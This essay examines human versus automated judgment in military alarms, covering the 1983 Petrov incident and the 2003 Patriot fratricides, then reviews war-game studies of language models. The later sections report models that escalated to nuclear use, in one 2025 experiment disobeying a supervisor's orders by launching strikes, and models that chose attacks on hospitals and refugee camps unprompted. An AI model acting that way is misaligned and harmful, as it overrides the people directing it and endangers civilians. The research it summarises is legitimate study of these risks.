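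His reasoning was abduction. An attack would explain the alarm but not the small number of missiles or the unconfirmed picture, whereas a fault would explain all three. Some invented figures show how much the small number matters. Suppose the system gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real surprise attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that 1% of real attacks would open with so few missiles, while 50% of false alarms show so few. The odds that this alarm is real are then

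(1 / 1,000) × (0.01 / 0.50) = 1 / 50,000

A computer could do this calculation, so the case does not prove that only a person could have reached the right answer. But someone would have had to foresee the problem and write a rule for it. A fixed rule to ignore small salvos would also have been dangerous, because an enemy who learned of it could have opened with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. Petrov could treat the small number of missiles as suspicious that night without committing anyone to ignore small salvos in the future.

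### What Petrov was authorised to do

According to Podvig, the computer sent the alarm to the next headquarters automatically, and Petrov could not have stopped it. The alarm apparently went all the way to the General Staff, and Petrov's own assessment followed it up the same chain. In the popular story, Petrov broke the rules by keeping the warning to himself. The arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis, whom WGBH quotes, said Petrov's protocols called for him to report it up the chain of command.

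He had no authority to launch anything, and three higher command centres stood between him and a decision: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If the General Staff had accepted the alarm as real, the procedure would have run like this:

1. The duty officer there would have set up a conference call with the country's leaders, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
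2. If they agreed, they would have sent a "preliminary command". In peacetime the nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command removed the block.
3. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. Only after that could the leaders have ordered a launch, and they could still have decided against one.

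The Soviet Union had adopted this procedure partly because its radars could not detect missiles early enough to allow a considered launch before the missiles landed. It planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. By 1983 it was moving towards launching while an attack was still under way, but still only after the first explosions.

Podvig concludes that the worst likely result of a wrong report from Petrov was a preliminary command. He wrote for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that some higher level would certainly have recognised the alarm as false, but by 2025 he was calling this likely. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought that leaders who were told of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate.

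Podvig's account fits the known procedure better, although he acknowledges that the documentary evidence is limited. Blair's fear is hard to dismiss entirely, because written procedures do not show how frightened leaders would have behaved. Petrov probably didn't prevent a nuclear war by himself, but he made a dangerous mistake less likely. He could not have known how much protection the other layers would provide.

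The division of work that night also had an advantage that popular accounts leave out. The computer passed on the alarm automatically, so a duty officer who froze could not have delayed the warning of a real attack. The officer interpreted the alarm, and the decision to wait for explosions then gave everyone above him time to correct their own mistakes.

In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed letting a reserve command post launch automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, but they never operated the system that way. Even if they had, it would not have launched on Oko's alarm, because there were no explosions to detect.

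### Whether one lucky case proves anything

Petrov's case shows that a person can catch an error that a machine's own checks have missed, but it can't show how often people do so. It is a single incident, remembered because he was right, and another officer might have confirmed the attack.

Podvig describes other false alarms, which make the case look less like an isolated event. In January 1978 a commander at a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme on the live computer to impress a visiting official. The higher command centres received a warning of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer processed a practice trajectory for an American missile as real. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure.

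The most informative case comes from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one (roughly 97%) recognised the order as a mistake, although the centres may have consulted each other, and Podvig does not say how long each took.

No real attack came in any of these cases, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have had a perfect record. The cases show that Soviet officers were good at rejecting false alarms, but not whether they would have recognised a real attack. The officers were also sceptical partly because they had seen the warning system fail and expected it to fail again. A more reliable system would give fewer false alarms, but its operators might be more inclined to believe the ones that did occur.

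### Why Patriot could fire by itself

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar, computers and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can run it in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only when a person authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires at anything that meets the set criteria unless a person stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces how its automatic mode came into use. The engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few non-hostile objects to hit. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

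That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile takes too many calculations in too little time for a person to control each step. The Army used the automatic mode, believed it had worked very well and came to rely on it. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public argument between the Army and outside scientists about how well Patriot had performed.

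In the 2003 invasion, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings. The pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot battery's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both airmen died instantly.

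The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types found around the world, and a descending Tornado fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The battery received no IFF response from the Tornado for at least two reasons. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a failed power supply, which may not have triggered a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry considered that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have prevented the Tornado from replying in either mode.

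The crew's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked alone, not that the machine chose its own targets.

Several changes might have saved the aircraft:

- A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the false label and the shot.
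- If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed.
- A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.
- A route that took account of the Patriot batteries might have kept the Tornado away from them.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and neither fear nor fatigue is among them. Time pressure mattered, but the crew were following their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising generic threats and gave little practice in spotting false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed IFF and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

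A calmer crew with the same display, the same training and no link to headquarters might well have fired too. Full automation would not have helped either, because the machine had produced the false label.

### The F/A-18

According to UPI (2003), Navy Lieutenant Nathan White wrote home that avoiding American Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns over Iraq. On 2 April, one shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his aircraft carrier.

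There are two accounts of how it happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version. In that version, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others more believable, and the operators became "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered two missiles launched.

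In Hawley's account, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, searched for the missile, detected White's jet and hit it.

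The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire and on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unfair, while a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Central Command's published summary does not explain how operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley's account does, though he published it nearly fourteen years later and gives few details of the evidence. His account is more convincing, and the launch order in the official summary may be the "ready" order, described by its effect.

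According to Hawley, the safeguard helped cause the accident. Commanders had added a human decision, but they placed it on the launcher switch, so an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. A separate command to fire would have given the officer time to pause, which he thought he already had.

According to Central Command, the operators mistakenly treated two similar reports as independent. If two radars each make a certain error 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will make it at once in only one case in 10,000, but if the same conditions cause the error in both, that rate may be one in 100. The second battery used the same kind of radar and software as the first, so its matching report deserved much less weight than one from a different kind of sensor or from a controller who knew the jet's route.

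### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success and identified three shortfalls behind the attacks on friendly forces:

- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
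- Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of working suited a heavy missile attack, which was a poor match for this war.

The board also counted a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Mistaken identity was therefore not limited to automated missiles.

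Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice, or once per 20,500 sorties. Patriots also engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so the two errors made up 18% of their 11 engagements. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, that share would have been about 0.2%. The software's accuracy would have been the same, but there would have been far more enemy missiles to engage.

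The computer may also have mislabelled aircraft that were never fired on. A reporter for CBS-11 News (2004) who had been with a Patriot battery during the war found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. If so, crews may have caught some of the errors, and counting only the two shootdowns would understate how often the computer was wrong.

The board recommended more operator involvement, along with changes to the software, displays and training. More involvement would help only if operators had evidence on which to base their decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a say in the decision to fire, but lacked evidence that the label on the screen was wrong.

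### Hawley's research on the crews

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the laboratory's study of that problem.

He concluded that people are bad at the job automation leaves them. A crew that watches a machine for hours while nothing happens loses track of the situation, and has to work it out again in the minute when it must decide. The crew also gets less practice at the decisions it would have to take over. Automation can therefore require more training, because only someone who understands how the machine classifies a target can tell when it has probably gone wrong.

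After 1991 the Army reduced both the training and the experience of Patriot crews. Training emphasised drills with known answers, and Hawley argues that this made the operators "brittle" in the same way as the software, because neither could cope well with unusual cases. He concludes that if the crew is poorly trained, the machine in practice makes the decisions by itself, even with people at the console. This conclusion applies to much of the debate about keeping people in control.

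Hawley had given the same warnings in an unpublished paper in 1992, so they were not just hindsight. However, *Patriot Wars* is mostly a personal account and reports no experiment comparing well-trained and badly trained crews. Later tests of Patriot software provide some support, because similar incidents still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script.

By 2017 the Army was teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its labels, and it had added exercises that resembled the 2003 incidents. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still left the job before they became proficient. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trustworthy intuition, a regular environment and long practice with clear feedback, are difficult to meet under this system of training and staffing.

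### Why Petrov could disagree and the Patriot crews did not

| | Oko, 1983 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About ten minutes | About one minute | Seconds between the key reports |
| Evidence besides the warning | Satellite picture, size of the attack, later the radars | An IFF query with no reply | Another battery with the same kind of radar |
| Knowledge of weak points | Petrov worked on the software | Training taught trust in the system | Commanders were wary after the Tornado, but the officer misjudged the effect of his order |
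| Freedom to disagree | He could report his own assessment | The crew could hold fire | Someone could have aborted the missile in flight |
| Cost of wrongly dismissing the warning | Radars and higher commands could still respond | The crew might die | A missile might hit troops |

The Patriot crews, like Petrov, were formally free to disagree with the machine, so that freedom explains little of the difference in outcome. It helped Petrov more because he had reasons to doubt the machine and time to think about them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had misleading evidence. The aircraft did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and a missile would not have answered either. But an aircraft with a dead transponder would also be silent, so the silence should have raised the crew's suspicion only a little, and even less in an air force whose IFF was known to work badly.

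Scepticism was also less dangerous for Petrov than for the Patriot crews. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, radars would have detected it within minutes, and Soviet retaliation did not depend on his speed. A Patriot crew that waited for more evidence about a real anti-radiation missile might have been killed before any arrived. It would therefore be unfair to judge the Patriot crews by Petrov's example, and dangerous to train every crew to doubt every alarm.

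Preparation is what could carry over from his case. Before any alarm sounds, someone has to give the crew a second source of evidence, teach them how the system fails, and ensure that a short delay is survivable.

### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Patriot with Aegis, the Navy system aboard the Vincennes. The two systems offer nearly the same choices. People can identify contacts by hand or leave it to the computer, and can authorise each shot or let the system fire unless they intervene. But Aegis has three automatic identification functions that a crew can switch on separately, while Patriot has a single automatic mode.

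CSET argues that the two services governed similar equipment very differently, and it calls the Army's approach a "bias towards the system". It concludes more broadly that an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can strengthen or weaken automation bias even when the technology stays the same.

The Army's own history may be better evidence for this than the comparison with the Navy. Ships and Patriot batteries meet different targets in different airspace, so a difference in their records might have nothing to do with training. The rules for Patriot's automatic mode changed several times, and each set gave the crew a different job. The Army advised against using the mode in 1984, relied on it after 1991, and tried to restrain it with the launcher switch after the Tornado was shot down. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without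 its permission, even in self-defence. The equipment also changed over those years, so this history doesn't isolate the effect of the rules either.

Navy practice does not prevent all such accidents. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship had mistaken a jet for an anti-ship missile. The officer responsible did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic. CSET accepts that mishaps can still happen even where an organisation works to reduce automation bias.

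### The missiles that Patriot stopped

The case against Patriot's automation is much weaker because people could not have calculated an interception in the time available. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as definite successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life.

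*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) cites the analyst Victoria Samson, who pointed out that the missiles Iraq fired in 2003 were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and that Patriot could not cope with low-flying cruise missiles. The board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but thought they were still somewhat demanding targets because they had a short range and had to be intercepted high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

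After the F/A-18 shootdown, a new rule required Patriot crews to get permission from the Air Force before firing. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but if it had, a rule meant to protect pilots could have led to the deaths of soldiers on the ground.

The conditions of a more recent attack suited the Patriot system better. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar. CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025), the military's own account issued within a day, states that American and Qatari Patriots defeated the attack without casualties among either country's personnel. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in The War Zone's *Largest Patriot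 Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched* that the crews expected an attack that evening and had orders to point their batteries north.

Those crews knew roughly when the missiles would come and from which direction, so people had resolved much of the ambiguity before the machine had to fire. Despite his criticism, Hawley also wants a high level of automation against a large missile attack, where a crew that trusts the system too little could be overwhelmed. He objects to leaving the same mode on when many friendly aircraft are flying.

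## Language models in simulated crises and targeting decisions

The software in Patriot and Oko sorted signals into a few categories that engineers fixed in advance. A large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, will answer almost any question an officer types, including what an unclear report means and whether to shoot. The US military is paying for such systems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the contracts, including one for Thunderforge, a prototype that uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in automated war games.

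Critics doubt that language models can do the reasoning that war demands. Identifying the mistakes each critic expects a machine to make helps in judging whether the tests support their doubts.

### What the critics predict

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) draws on economics to argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, but that a decision needs more than a prediction. Georgia Tech summarises the parts of a decision as data, a prediction, a judgment about goals and values, and an action.

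Some invented figures show why the judgment matters. Suppose software estimates a probability *p* that a convoy is carrying weapons, and that otherwise it is carrying wounded people. On a simple weighing of outcomes, a commander attacks only if

*p* × (value of destroying the weapons) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of killing the wounded)

A commander who considers the harm four times as large as the value needs *p* to exceed 80%, while one who considers it twenty times as large needs *p* to exceed about 95%. If the software estimates 90%, only the first attacks. A better prediction can't show which commander weighs the harm against the value correctly.

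Goldfarb and Lindsay expect easier prediction to make good data and clear judgment more valuable, but warn that war makes both scarce. According to the abstract reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), enemies will also try to attack both. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore predict friction and confusion in armed forces that rely on AI, but do not name a particular task at which it must fail.

Prediction and judgment are hard to separate in a working headquarters. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA*, expects the line between them to blur. An essay for E-International Relations (2022) compares a military decision to a recipe, in which changing an ingredient changes the dish no matter who serves it. If a planning tool lists the fastest attack first, its ranking already reflects a judgment about the value of speed, even if a person makes the final choice.

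Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* that command depends on abduction, while machine learning relies on induction. Induction means generalising from past cases, as when someone concludes that a street which was safe on 100 mornings is probably safe today. Hunter and Bowen hold that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not make AI much more useful for tactical or strategic command decisions.

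This argument is weakest where it infers what a system can do from how it learned. People also learn from past cases, and nobody concludes that they can only repeat them. A machine trained by induction might acquire a working substitute for abduction, and only a test can show whether it has.

In August 2009, Ray Ramos's US Army Ranger platoon had been in a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan for 20 hours. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that in close combat on the ground, "AI computes; it does not judge." He gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and says a soldier has to infer which. He accepts that autonomous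 weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

Ramos's own story fits poorly with this conclusion. An experienced leader with elite troops and several agreeing sources made the wrong call, and Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped. That supports giving a platoon leader better tools, but it is not evidence that a person would judge better than a machine. The fact that a system computes does not show that its answers are worse, either. The question of error depends on whether the system mistakes the playing child for the bomber more often than a tired soldier does.

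| Critic | Where a machine should fail | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb and Lindsay | Deciding what an outcome is worth; predicting from scarce or corrupted data | A machine whose priorities stay steady and match those of the people it serves |
| Hunter and Bowen | Command decisions at every level, however much data it has | A machine that regularly finds the right explanation for new and ambiguous events |
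| Ramos | Reading intentions at close range among civilians | A machine that matches soldiers on the same confusing street scenes |

The tests of language models apply mostly to the first two rows. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. A chatbot's advice about a nuclear crisis, whether reckless or good, is poor evidence about the safety of a drone's vision system.

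### War games between models

In an early test by Rivera and colleagues (2024), language models ran eight invented countries, and another model described the consequences of their actions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, report that most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

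Most of these tests don't compare models with human experts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did, by giving both a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes more cautious wording from Lamparth and colleagues, that model responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". The experts were also playing a game, and a more aggressive move is not necessarily a mistake. But a staff that used those models in place of experts would sometimes have received different advice.

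Payne's own games are from February 2026 and used three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the situation, including its opponent's intentions and credibility.
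2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about the change.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 there from a lower level of nuclear escalation the other two times. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

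Payne contrasts the 95% with the fact that no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The contrast is not very fair, because the game had a winner, the prompts described one leader as inclined to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. People may also use nuclear weapons more readily in a game than in office. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by the war-gaming scholar John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games make escalation more likely because they hide the harm it would do to people. The right comparison is with people playing the same game, but Payne did not report one.

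### A deadline without fear

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of its games without one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. If the games were independent, chance would produce a split this lopsided about 3% of the time (15 / 495).

GPT-5.2's choices changed as the deadline approached, though nothing suggests that it was frightened. In one deadline game it even produced a warning that time pressure might be "biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". This matters for the case for automation, which assumes that pressure distorts human decisions but not those of machines.

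A less worrying explanation is that a player about to lose on the final turn gains nothing by waiting, so a calm person might take more risks too. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

Jensen and colleagues gave eight language models the same crises with and without added sentences that described the danger as a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The additions increased the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. They had no significant effect on the other five models. Language models learn from human writing, in which desperate leaders often take extreme measures, so some models may reproduce an effect of pressure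 without feeling any. But the added sentences also mentioned a nuclear strike, and that alone may have made the models more likely to choose a nuclear option.

### Forecasts that had a right answer

A forecast of an opponent's next move in a war game can be checked against what the opponent does, while most other choices in the game have no correct answer. Payne scored the options on a scale where first use of a tactical nuclear weapon is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models generally identified their opponents' habits and often exploited them to win.

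The forecasts failed badly when an opponent changed its behaviour. In several deadline games, GPT-5.2 held back for many turns and then escalated sharply near the end. Before one such move, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "'crying wolf' behaviour may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but it still forecast only another threat.

This looks very much like the failure that Hunter and Bowen predict. The forecast extended a past pattern, although Gemini had already stated the alternative explanation. But people also learn to ignore someone who repeatedly raises false alarms. The result would be evidence of a difference between people and machines only if human players detected the same deception more often.

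The accidents also had a true explanation that the other side could in principle have guessed. Payne reports that the players could not tell an accident from a deliberate escalation, but they saw only the action itself, whereas Petrov had the satellite picture and the odd size of the attack to go on. A test of abduction needs to supply clues like those and check whether the player uses them.

### GPT-5.2 in three tests

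Two other tests in 2026 also included GPT-5.2. The results differ so much that no single one measures the model's general tendency to recommend nuclear war.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They made versions of each scenario with different real countries, and eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Scale AI is also on the team building Thunderforge, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though the findings do little to promote the product.

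Touchent used a board game in which two countries compete for an invented resource. On the last move, the model advises the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch wins the game at once, and the opponent cannot retaliate. The prompt states that the leadership expects to win and contains nothing about civilians or ethics.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
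| Payne | A long crisis between two nuclear powers | In 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, with five possible answers | In less than 2% of its answers |
| Touchent | The final move against a defenceless opponent | In 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the version |

Part of the gap comes from the length of the games, because a longer game offers more chances to use a weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If each turn carried an independent 2% chance of weapon use, the chance of at least one use over 16 turns would be about 28% (1 − 0.98¹⁶), still well below 64%.

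The aim of each exercise probably explains more of the difference. Under Touchent's rules a launch is the best move, so a model that launches is following its instructions. Jensen and colleagues set no winning condition, and a model could choose restraint without losing anything. A model that shows restraint when asked a neutral question may not do so when instructed to win, so an armed force has to test it with the orders, goals and options it will have in use.

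### Changing the words, or only asking again

Small changes to a prompt also changed the advice. In one version of Touchent's game, the adviser's country was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in no runs in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, which the model had presumably been doing anyway, the rate rose to 93%. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

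Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps that wide. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese, but the effect was not general, since five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. An officer would have little reason to expect that telling a model which language to reason in would affect its advice on whether to destroy a country.

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, language models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Prompts with such mixed results accounted for 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers.

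A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an officer who asks once sees only one of the possible answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommends one, then present the answer as independent support.

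This instability undermines one of the better arguments for machine judgment. The formulas in Kahneman and Klein's review often beat professionals, largely because they gave the same weight to the same evidence every time. A language model with the settings that Jensen and colleagues used is not that consistent. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but the answer may still change when someone rewords the question, and a repeatable answer may also be a bad one. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

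Jensen and colleagues did not measure how often experts would change their own answers, so the 43% does not show that models are less consistent than people. The benchmark also cannot show which answers were wrong. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The difference could be a prejudice learned in training or a reasonable reflection of the two countries' positions. When the models advised China, 25% of their answers mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

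The fixed menu omits some of the best choices a real adviser has. Jensen and colleagues list private signals, talks with allies and requests for more information among the missing options. When they allowed "none of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control and proposed conditional cooperation each time. In an ambiguous crisis, the sensible answer may well be to wait and look for a second source, but a model can't get credit for that answer if the menu doesn't include it.

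### Strikes on targets labelled as civilian

Drinkall's benchmark has clearer wrong answers because it tests compliance with the law of war. He ran 30 simulated air conflicts with each of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In every simulation, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns and chose three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Half of the options were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

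| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

With six countries each taking three actions per turn over 14 turns, a simulation contains up to 252 actions. Llama therefore chose a civilian target about once in 73 actions and Gemini about once in 280. A reviewer who read a few dozen recommendations from either model might see nothing wrong, but a fault in 1% of recommendations would appear many times over a whole campaign.

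In these errors, the menu stated that the target was a hospital or a refugee camp, and the model chose an attack that this label ruled out. The model did not have to infer anything from a blurred picture or an odd movement, unlike in the cases that Ramos or Hunter and Bowen have in mind. A simple rule check, like the one in Arkin's ethical governor, could have blocked every one of these strikes, but it would not protect a hospital that other software had labelled as a barracks.

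The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall used three past attacks to estimate how many civilians a strike on each type of target would kill. The average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Three attacks are too few for a reliable estimate, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparison. Still, the increase is a reason to test models over many turns. Jensen and colleagues, who asked single questions, could not have detected a model that starts carefully and becomes more willing to accept civilian deaths as a war continues.

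Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models openly unlawful orders to see whether they would refuse. Drinkall argues that such refusals are useful but not enough. In his simulations, models sometimes chose to bomb a refugee camp without being ordered to, so a model that refuses unlawful orders could still make such a choice on its own.

Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and that he has no human baseline. The three models are also old by 2026 standards. The results show that commercial models of that generation could break a plain rule without being told to, but not that officers in the same game would have broken it less often, or that current models still break it.

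### Whether the limits are permanent

Claims about what AI can never do have often proved wrong. In their notes, Hunter and Bowen write that general AI "only exists in science fiction" and cite a former insider's view that no known research programme could lead to it. For years a reasoning test called ARC-AGI seemed to support such doubts. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The player must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

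GPT-4o, a leading model when OpenAI released it in May 2024, scored about 5%. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the set limit on computing power. With about 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%.

Solving these puzzles takes something close to abduction. A player sees several unexplained changes, thinks of a rule that would account for them, and drops it if one example does not fit. A rise from about 5% to 75.7% within a year is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that more data and computing power cannot help with this sort of reasoning. Hunter and Bowen could reply that war is much less orderly than a puzzle, or that a system which works through a problem at length before answering is no longer the "narrow" machine learning they criticised. Both replies have some force, but they narrow the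 original claim. If the limit applies only to certain systems or situations, people have to run tests to find out which ones.

The score is still weak evidence of how reliable such a model would be in war. A puzzle's rules stay the same while the player works them out, and a wrong answer harms nobody. A crew with a minute to decide may also lack the time or computing power that raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%.

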